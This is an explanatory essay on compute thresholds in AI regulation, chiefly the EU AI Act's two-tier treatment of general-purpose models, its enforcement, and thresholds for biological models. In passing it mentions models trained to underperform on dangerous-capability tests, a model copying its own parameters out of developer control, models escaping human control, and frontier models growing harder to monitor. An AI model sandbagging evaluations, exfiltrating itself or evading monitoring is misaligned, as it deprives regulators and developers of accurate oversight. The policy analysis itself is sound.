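# AI regulation that combines a fixed hazard floor with a top tier that follows the frontier

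## Two kinds of threshold and the reason to combine them

AI laws that single out the most powerful models usually identify them with a threshold. Once a model passes it, the developer takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or checking the model for dangerous abilities. Most existing thresholds are fixed. The EU AI Act puts its heavier duties on general-purpose models (those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and that President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26. Other proposals tie the threshold to the most advanced models of the day, so that it rises as models improve. A combined scheme has a fixed threshold and a moving one above it.

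### Training compute and the frontier

During training, a computer runs through a large body of data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the distance a car has travelled, with a chip's operations per second corresponding to the car's speed. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would keep about a thousand of these chips busy for a year.

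People in the field compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^26 is one order of magnitude larger than 10^25.

The frontier is the set of most advanced models at a given date, measured by training compute or by capability. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about seventeen months. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers now publish little about their training runs, so larger ones may well exist.

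The frontier by capability can be a different set of models from the frontier by compute, because training methods improve and a developer with better methods can overtake a larger run. Algorithmic efficiency is the yearly factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the compute needed in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a factor of about 2.5 a year.

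A fixed threshold is a trigger set at a constant value, which can be an amount of compute or a named dangerous capability. A frontier-indexed threshold applies to models within a set distance of the frontier, called its window. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold one order of magnitude below the highest-compute model at any given time. With Grok 4 as the frontier, that threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would rise automatically when a developer finished a larger training run. The EU and the Biden order both chose an intermediate option, a fixed value that officials may revise. It can work like a moving threshold if the officials act in time.

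### Compute as a first filter

Nobody thinks that arithmetic is dangerous in itself. The case for counting it is mostly practical.

Because chips are expensive, developers plan large training runs carefully and can say before training starts whether a model will cross a compute threshold, whereas capability tests can't be run until the model exists. Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relations, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its error on the training task, and lower error tends to go with greater ability on real problems. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chip time for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 FLOP about $70 million, before staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small firms without a written exemption.

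Compute thresholds are also harder to evade than capability tests. A developer who cuts training compute to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model, but one who wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities may be able to train the model to underperform on it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so outsiders could in principle check compute figures, though in practice they mostly don't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined three jurisdictions with compute rules and found that all of them rely on developers' own reports.

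Compute thresholds measure risk only indirectly. Compute correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", and they base their main argument on this limitation: the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final the duties it triggers should be. Crossing a compute threshold should require a developer to notify the authorities, test the model and assess its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs.

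They allow some precautions at the compute threshold, such as protecting the model's parameters against theft, as long as the developer can drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary. They are also less concerned about a threshold so high that only a few rich companies cross it. Regulators outside AI use a similar approach. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and conducts the thorough study only if it does.

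Others have reached similar conclusions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) criticises compute thresholds for ignoring how widely people use a model, but concludes that, if lawmakers use them at all, they may work best as a cheap initial screen. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from autumn 2024, argues that without a filter, somebody has to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no danger.

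One part of Heim and Koessler's case now looks dated. They recommended counting only pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, partly because the later phases usually used only about 1 percent as much compute. Then developers began training models at length to reason through problems. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes compute for reasoning training growing about tenfold every three to five months, a pace at which it could soon make up most of the total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because developers now also get better results by using more compute when the model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that no existing compute regime attaches any duty to compute used at that stage, but it still regards the training threshold as a useful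 pre-screen. That seems right, because a threshold that misses some dangerous models can still save a great deal of work, so long as nobody assumes that every model below it is safe.

### Three bands around the frontier

Using compute as the filter still requires someone to choose a threshold. Heim and Koessler sort the possible thresholds into three bands by their position relative to the frontier.

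- **Above the frontier** are models larger than any yet built. They matter most, because their abilities are the hardest to predict. A rule confined to them burdens very few developers but may miss dangerous models that already exist.
- **At the frontier** are the largest models in existence. Some of these had begun to show warning signs when Heim and Koessler wrote, and a government may want to verify a developer's assurances for itself.
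- **Below the frontier**, a line gives a wide margin of safety, and it also puts duties on many developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

In mid-2024 they set the bands at 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP for above the frontier, 10^25 to 10^26 for at the frontier, and 10^24 to 10^25 for below it. Biden's order set its threshold above the frontier, and the EU set its threshold at the frontier.

Those figures are now out of date. If Grok 4 marks the top of the middle band and each band still spans one order of magnitude, the middle band now runs from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the lowest band starts at 5 × 10^24. In two years, the EU's unchanged threshold of 10^25 FLOP has gone from the bottom edge of the middle band to well inside the lowest.

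Whether a threshold should move with the frontier depends on which danger the lawmaker has in mind. Failing to move is a defect if the threshold was meant to follow the frontier. But a threshold meant to catch every model capable of a particular harm should stay tied to that harm, however far the frontier advances.

### Known hazards and new frontier risks

New frontier models pose a risk because they may have abilities that nobody has yet seen. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) call this the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly with scale, but particular skills can appear suddenly, and users keep discovering new ones long after release. Researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are, but the problem remains even if skills emerge gradually, because no developer can test for everything a general-purpose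 model might do. The paper therefore advises regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to warrant regulation.

A known hazard is an ability whose danger people already understand. The standard example is the ability to help a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. If a frontier model can do this today, it will still be able to do it just as well in two years, even though the largest training runs will be twenty-five times bigger at the recent rate of growth and the model will no longer be at the frontier.

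Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of why these two dangers drift apart. Money buys performance in two steps: hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. If i is the investment, f_h the first step and f_a the second, then performance is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

and both functions improve from year to year. Two things follow. A given performance gets cheaper, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Their illustration of falling cost is an image classifier with 93 percent accuracy, which took over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

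Suppose a dangerous ability appears at a certain level of performance. The biggest spender reaches it first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then, the biggest spender may have reached a second dangerous ability that nobody had encountered before. Because large developers encounter new dangers first, Pilz and colleagues say that overseeing them addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

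The time can be short, because a developer may publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and then nobody else needs to pay for the training. Leaks have the same effect. In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted them on several websites within a week.

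The distinction is not sharp. A known hazard can shrink, because defenders with stronger models may find and fix the software flaws that a weaker model could exploit. Pilz and colleagues are more pessimistic about biology, where even a very capable protein model may fail to find a cure for something that a weaker one designed. New dangers also don't always start with the largest training runs. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took, and tools of that kind could matter for weapons. A threshold designed for general-purpose models will miss these tools whether it is fixed or follows the frontier.

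### How each threshold fails alone

A lawmaker who sets only one threshold has to decide whether it should rise or fall over time. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let smaller training runs reach a given ability. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also bring more small developers within the scope of the rules, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge the dilemma. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the second approach, describing the 10^26 threshold as intended to rise so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. The piece in Transformer mentions the choice in its last paragraph and calls it tricky, but doesn't settle it.

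| Trigger used alone | What it gets right | How it fails | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold at 10^25 FLOP | Keeps an old model in scope for as long as it can do harm | Fills up with ordinary models | The line was at the frontier in mid-2024; Grok 4 used fifty times as much compute |
| Frontier-indexed threshold with a window of one order of magnitude | Stays on the newest and least understood models | Releases models that are still dangerous | A model at the frontier on its first day drops out after about seventeen months, whatever it can do |

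The first failure can be seen in past data. Two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* was published. The seventeen months in the second row depend on the growth rate. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for that rate is four to six times a year, so the model would exit between about fifteen and twenty months after its release.

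Anderljung and colleagues point out that a fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated, because the same number of FLOP yields greater capabilities over time. If language models improved at the rate Pilz and colleagues report for image recognition, an ability that needed 10^25 FLOP today would need about 1.6 × 10^24 in two years. The threshold would then cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones trained with less compute. A fixed capability threshold would avoid this problem, but it would rely on tests that are harder to run and easier to game.

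A combined scheme uses a separate threshold for each concern. The hazard floor is fixed and is meant to cover every model able to cause a given serious harm, however far behind the frontier it is. The top tier carries the heaviest duties and is meant to cover only models at or near the frontier. In principle, regulators can then raise the upper threshold without exempting older models that are still dangerous, and keep the lower one fixed without imposing frontier duties on every ordinary model. But the floor works only if someone can define and detect the hazard, the top tier works only if someone can locate the frontier, and developers and regulators have to pay for both.

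## How the EU AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two classes

Under the EU's rules, the developer of a general-purpose model normally has some basic duties if the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and much heavier ones if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Neither figure works quite like the floor or the top tier in a combined scheme, although the two-level structure is similar.

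Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sell access to it in Europe from early 2027. That much compute is three times the higher figure and about a seventeenth of what was used to train Grok 4. The Act calls the company the model's provider, a term for anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are headquartered.

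### The lower class

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so a small developer can't easily tell from it whether a model qualifies.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute to help decide which models count as general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The guidelines don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

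The figure is based on one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles. According to that recital, a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. A single compute figure can reflect both criteria because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A billion-parameter model trained on plenty of data typically uses 10^23 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after a public consultation because some of the smaller models it had first used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it decided that these didn't represent the models the Act should cover.

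The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication, and a model's range of tasks can override it. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech. It passes the threshold and generates text, but it isn't general-purpose because it does only one thing. The same is true of a model trained with that much compute that only plays chess or simulates the weather. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

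The company's language model clearly qualifies. Under *Article 53*, its provider then has four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and hand this to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory body for AI) on request;
- to give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and can't do;
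- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and the need for a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, a provider must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. An open-weight model doesn't qualify if its licence allows only research or requires companies to negotiate separately once they pass a certain number of users. The licence may, however, forbid uses that would put public safety at significant risk.

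### Why 10^23 FLOP is not a hazard floor

The 10^23 FLOP threshold identifies models that can do many different things, whereas a hazard floor is tied to a particular harm. Versatility is a poor guide to danger. A specialised protein-design tool could use ten times as much compute and still fall outside the general-purpose rules because, like a weather model, it has a narrow use. The threshold also covers many small language models that nobody has reason to fear, since 10^23 FLOP is one five-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

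The duties fit this reading. Article 53 requires a provider to document its tests, but not to look for any particular dangerous ability. A provider that found one would have no duty under that article to act on it. The open-source exemption would also be strange in a rule about hazards. Nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are released, so open releases would need special attention under a hazard floor. The Commission's reason for the lighter treatment is that open release contributes to research and already provides much of the transparency that the documentation is meant to provide.

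The 10^23 FLOP threshold determines who has to keep records and respect copyright, but it doesn't separate dangerous models from safe ones. This helps businesses that build on other people's models and gives the AI Office a way to ask questions about a model.

### A moving definition and a fixed number

The Act calls models in the upper class general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 51 places a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this definition compares a model with the frontier, whether the model meets it can change whenever someone releases a better one.

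In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the phrase as setting a qualifying level that it expects to change as capabilities increase. It had already tied systemic risk to the most advanced models at a given time in a set of questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

In practice, though, a model can enter the upper class without anyone comparing it to the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can amend this threshold, but until it does, the threshold stays fixed as the frontier moves, even though the upper class is defined relative to the frontier.

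The difference hardly mattered when the Act became law, because only a handful of models had passed 10^25 FLOP, but it matters more each year. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, complained about this when the Code came out in July 2025. They had written the chapter for the few providers with the most advanced models, but their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

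The definition would be hard to apply even if someone tried, because the Act sets no limit on how far behind the leader a model may be. Read strictly, "match or exceed" covers only models that equal the very best, but the plural "most advanced models" implies a group. Heim and Koessler used a window of one order of magnitude as an example. With that window, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company's model would fall just below it. A wider window would include the model. The definition also doesn't settle how to treat a model that leads in programming but lags in biology.

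Article 3(65) creates a further difficulty by defining a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Suppose that the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon first appears at the frontier and that, three years later, dozens of cheap models have it. On a literal reading, the risk is then no longer specific to the most advanced models and stops being systemic, although it has probably grown. The chairs wanted the Commission to announce that it would interpret the duties as applying only to risks specific to the frontier. That would spare providers of ordinary models much work, but it would do the opposite of a hazard floor, which covers a dangerous capability however common it becomes.

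Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to deal with cyberattacks, manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, models that escape human control, and incidents involving nuclear, biological or chemical materials. None of these dangers becomes less serious when more models can cause it. But the list only sets out what providers in the upper class should look for, and isn't used to decide which models belong in that class.

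### Counting the compute and notifying the Commission

Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will meet it. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts, so the company in the example must report its model before the model has been trained. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP must keep tracking its compute use throughout the model's life, in case later training raises the total above that threshold.

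The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and includes the method used to estimate it. The Commission accepts a best estimate with an error margin of 30 percent. The company's true total would therefore lie between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold either way. But a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 could have used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly more than the threshold, and still have complied with the guidelines.

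The Commission counts training compute differently for the two classes. For the lower class, it counts only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the upper class, it counts nearly all compute used to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A provider that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to update parameters and 2 × 10^24 to generate private training data therefore reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and has to notify the Commission. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training compute, but the EU's broader count is better suited to the growth of reasoning training since then.

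In distillation, a developer uses a large "parent" model to help train a smaller one, which can pick up much of the parent's ability. The provider of the smaller model need not count the compute that trained the parent. This exclusion matters a great deal for danger, because a distilled model can be considerably more capable than its official compute figure suggests. It is understandable, though, since otherwise the total for every model with a large ancestor would have to include the ancestor's compute. Providers may also leave out failed experiments, safety tests, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training.

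### Arguing a model out of the upper class

A provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing, with its notification, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The guidelines allow it to argue that the model does not, or will not, match the most advanced models, because systemic risks are specific to high-impact capabilities and a model without those capabilities can't present them. The moving definition can therefore still affect the outcome for a model above the fixed compute threshold.

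The company would have some support for its case. Its model uses a seventeenth of the compute of the largest known run, which puts it about 21 months behind at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and three times that threshold is a small excess by current standards. But compute alone won't settle the matter, because the Commission also wants achieved or forecast benchmark scores and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, data and training techniques.

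The procedure favours caution. The provider bears the burden of proof, its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question, and submitting them doesn't suspend any duties. If the Commission agrees, the upper-class duties end on the day the provider is told, and the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission is inclined to refuse, it first sends the provider a draft decision to respond to. A provider can't rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk that the duties are meant to manage.

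Timing is also a problem because the Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, but the provider often has to notify before training begins. The provider may then have to argue from forecasts about a model that will compete with a later generation. If training takes six months, the largest training runs will have a little more than doubled in size by the time it finishes.

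Article 52 ties the rebuttal to the notification and has no express procedure for a model that was rightly classified under the presumption but has since fallen well behind the frontier. The safety chapter's drafters asked for a rapid and reliable way to contest the presumption. A faster procedure would help new models that are arguably not at the frontier, but it would help older ones less.

Some old models will still be dangerous, so keeping them in the class isn't necessarily a mistake. For those models the presumption works rather like a hazard floor, although nobody set it by asking how much compute a given hazard requires.

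### Bringing a smaller model in

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026), the panel has 60 members.

*Annex XIII* of the Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, lists the criteria the European Commission must consider. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and the compute, for which estimated cost, training time or energy use can be substituted. According to a Commission FAQ, a model's autonomy, access to tools and reach in the EU market can also decide a designation.

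Under Article 52, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. It can ask again six months after a refusal. The article doesn't expressly provide this way to leave the upper class for models above the compute threshold. It also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models in that class.

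Designation corrects for the weakness of compute as a proxy. If a developer matched the leading models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would fall below the compute threshold, but the Commission could still designate it. Designation is less helpful with a known hazard. Article 51 requires capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and a cheap, mediocre model with one dangerous skill is not obviously equivalent to them. The Commission could perhaps argue that the potential harm amounts to an equivalent impact, but the text uses the frontier as its standard throughout.

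### The heavier duties and the Code's two devices

Once the company's model is in the upper class, the open-source exemption no longer applies and Article 55 adds four duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Serious incidents include deaths and major disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission also counts serious security breaches, such as a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control.

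The Act leaves the details to the Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that follows the Code has a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance. Under the safety chapter, each signatory writes a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

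The risk tiers in Measure 4.1 are the part of the framework closest to a hazard floor. A signatory defines levels of dangerous capability and describes the safety and security measures it would need on reaching each one. It also estimates when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. For biological weapons, a lower tier might be a model that explains published methods clearly, and a higher one a model that guides a novice through the practical obstacles. (These two levels are only an illustration, since the signatories write their own.)

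Tiers of this kind don't change when the frontier advances. If a company's model reaches the higher tier, it needs the corresponding safeguards, even if twenty stronger models are on the market. Unlike the hazard floor of a combined scheme, these tiers apply only within the upper class, so a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP isn't subject to them unless the Commission designates it. And because each signatory defines its own tiers, two companies with equally dangerous models may set different thresholds.

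The other device is that a signatory may do less work on a model it can show to be as safe as a reference model that has already been examined. METR (2025), a research group that tests frontier models, has published a template for company frameworks with a separate heading for "similarly safe or safer models" in the risk assessment process. An obvious use is for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that its developer has already assessed in full. Under a more general principle in the chapter, signatories needn't repeat assessments that still fit the risks.

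This partly makes up for the fixed threshold. As more ordinary models pass 10^25 FLOP, some providers could get relief by comparing their model with an older one, without having to show that their model is far from the frontier. Safety is also a better reason for relief than age. But the comparison relies on the original assessment, so if testers missed a dangerous ability in the reference model, a similar model would have the same ability and also be treated as safe. The relief also leaves the model in the upper class, so its provider still has to notify and answer to the AI Office under Article 55.

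### Three models compared

The next table shows the company's model between a small one and one the size of Grok 4. All three are assumed to be language models new to the EU market, with the frontier at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the frontier model's compute | One thousandth | About one seventeenth | All of it |
| Duties under Article 53 | Yes, with an open-source exemption if it qualifies | Yes, in full | Yes, in full |
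| Presumption of systemic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| How its class could change | Designation by the Commission | Successful rebuttal | Rebuttal, with little prospect of success |
| Within one order of magnitude of the frontier | No | No | Yes |

The Act and a purely frontier-indexed rule with a tenfold window currently classify only the middle model differently. If the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, they will also classify the largest model, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, differently in two years. The frontier would then be about 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP, 25 times the model's compute, so the model would fall outside the window, but the Act's presumption would still apply to it.

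Suppose that each of the three models can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The provider of the largest must test for this ability and reduce the risk. The provider of the middle model must do the same unless its rebuttal succeeds. It could argue that the model is generally well behind the leaders, though that has no direct bearing on the weapon risk. The Commission would presumably scrutinize such a case, and it can still designate the model later if it accepts the provider's arguments. The smallest model is the least covered, because its provider has no duty to look for the ability. The Commission may therefore never learn of it, and if the model is open-source, there may be no technical documentation to request.

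Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the three models, that is about 1.7 × 10^23, 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for any upper-class model. If the largest model's developer has kept its figures secret, a company that modifies the model can therefore become its provider with a fiftieth of the compute otherwise required. The Commission concedes that few modifications are that large at present. The rule is meant to exempt ordinary fine-tuning, and it measures the compute used for a change rather than what the change enables the model to do.

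### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

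According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues with providers and keeps its formal powers for cases where these don't suffice. It may not have the staff for much beyond these dialogues. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. The chairs of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

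The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues. The two sets correspond roughly to the two classes, with questions about danger for the upper class and about records and copyright for the lower.

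Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, urged the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results, which matters because providers normally enter the class with those duties by reporting their own compute figures.

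*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code, and reports that X signed only the safety chapter and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them. According to the guidelines, it may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

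The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, the two-week deadline, the rebuttal, the power to designate and the open-source exemption as legislators wrote them in 2024. The Commission's online edition marks the passages that the Omnibus amended, and Articles 51, 52 and 53 carry no such marks in the version of 27 July 2026. Elsewhere in the Act, the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category based on how people use AI, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. It also banned, from December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

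## The fixed floor: defining a hazard that does not depend on the frontier

A hazard floor needs a measurement that keeps its meaning when better models appear. The EU's lower class lacks one because it sorts models by versatility. Governments and companies have instead tried measuring the compute used to train a model in a dangerous field and the model's performance in tests of a dangerous ability. Researchers advising the European Commission have also suggested counting a model's users to address harms that come from wide use.

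### A compute line for biology

Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained something close to a hazard floor. The order (Federal Register, 2023) set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" (the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins). Biological models are much smaller than language models, so a single threshold would have either missed them or covered many harmless chatbots.

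Companies did the measuring themselves. A company above either threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's parameters, how it protected them, and what adversarial testing had found. Until the government published guidance on testing, the company also had to report any results on whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop or use. The order didn't require anyone to hold back a dangerous model. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to define better technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and the two thresholds applied in the meantime.

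Here is how some well-known biological models compare with the two thresholds.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | About 10^20 | A thousandth | A millionth |
| ESM3, smallest version | About 6.5 × 10^21 (estimate) | About a fifteenth | Less than a ten-thousandth |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | About 11 times | About 1 percent |
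| Evo 2 | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22.5 times | About 2 percent |

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the developer offers the two larger ones only through an interface with safety filters (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*).

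The ESM3 paper attributes 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version of the model, but the figure almost certainly belongs to the largest. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token (a piece of training data). With the reported 771 billion tokens, that gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the smallest version and 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* also supports assigning the figure to the largest version. It describes Evo 2, a model of DNA, as double the size of the largest ESM3, which is true of their compute but not of their parameters.

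If that's right, the biological threshold would have covered the version of ESM3 behind filters but not the one anybody can run at home. The larger version is probably better at hard tasks, but Qureshi and colleagues say the core functions are the same in all three versions.

A fixed compute threshold suits biological models better than language models in one respect. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov looked at more than 360 biological models and found that their training compute grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed markedly. Evo 2, the largest biological model the Center for Health Security knew of when it wrote, used less than a quarter of the compute that puts a general-purpose model in the EU's upper class. The number of biological models above a threshold of 10^23 therefore grows more slowly than the number of chatbots above a general threshold.

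The word "primarily" is a bigger problem. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that regulators would struggle to verify how much biological data went into a model, and to decide how much is too much when it is mixed with other data. Suppose a developer trains a language model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of it used on biological sequences. That tenth is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the total for Evo 2. Neither threshold would have covered the model, because it isn't primarily biological and its total is below 10^26 FLOP.

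The kind of data matters as well as the amount. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model performs poorly on them. Another developer could include those genomes and get a more worrying model with the same compute. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposes oversight for biological models trained with more than about 10^26 operations on very large amounts of sequence or structure data, and a lower threshold for those trained on especially sensitive data that isn't widely available. This tracks the hazard more closely, but somebody has to keep a list of sensitive data and find out who has used it.

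Some dangerous tools need so little compute that no usable threshold, however low, would catch them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that normally avoids toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that goal, it produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several kinds of harmful campaign with the compute that businesses and universities use for ordinary work. It concluded that limits low enough to stop the small systems would disrupt much of that work.

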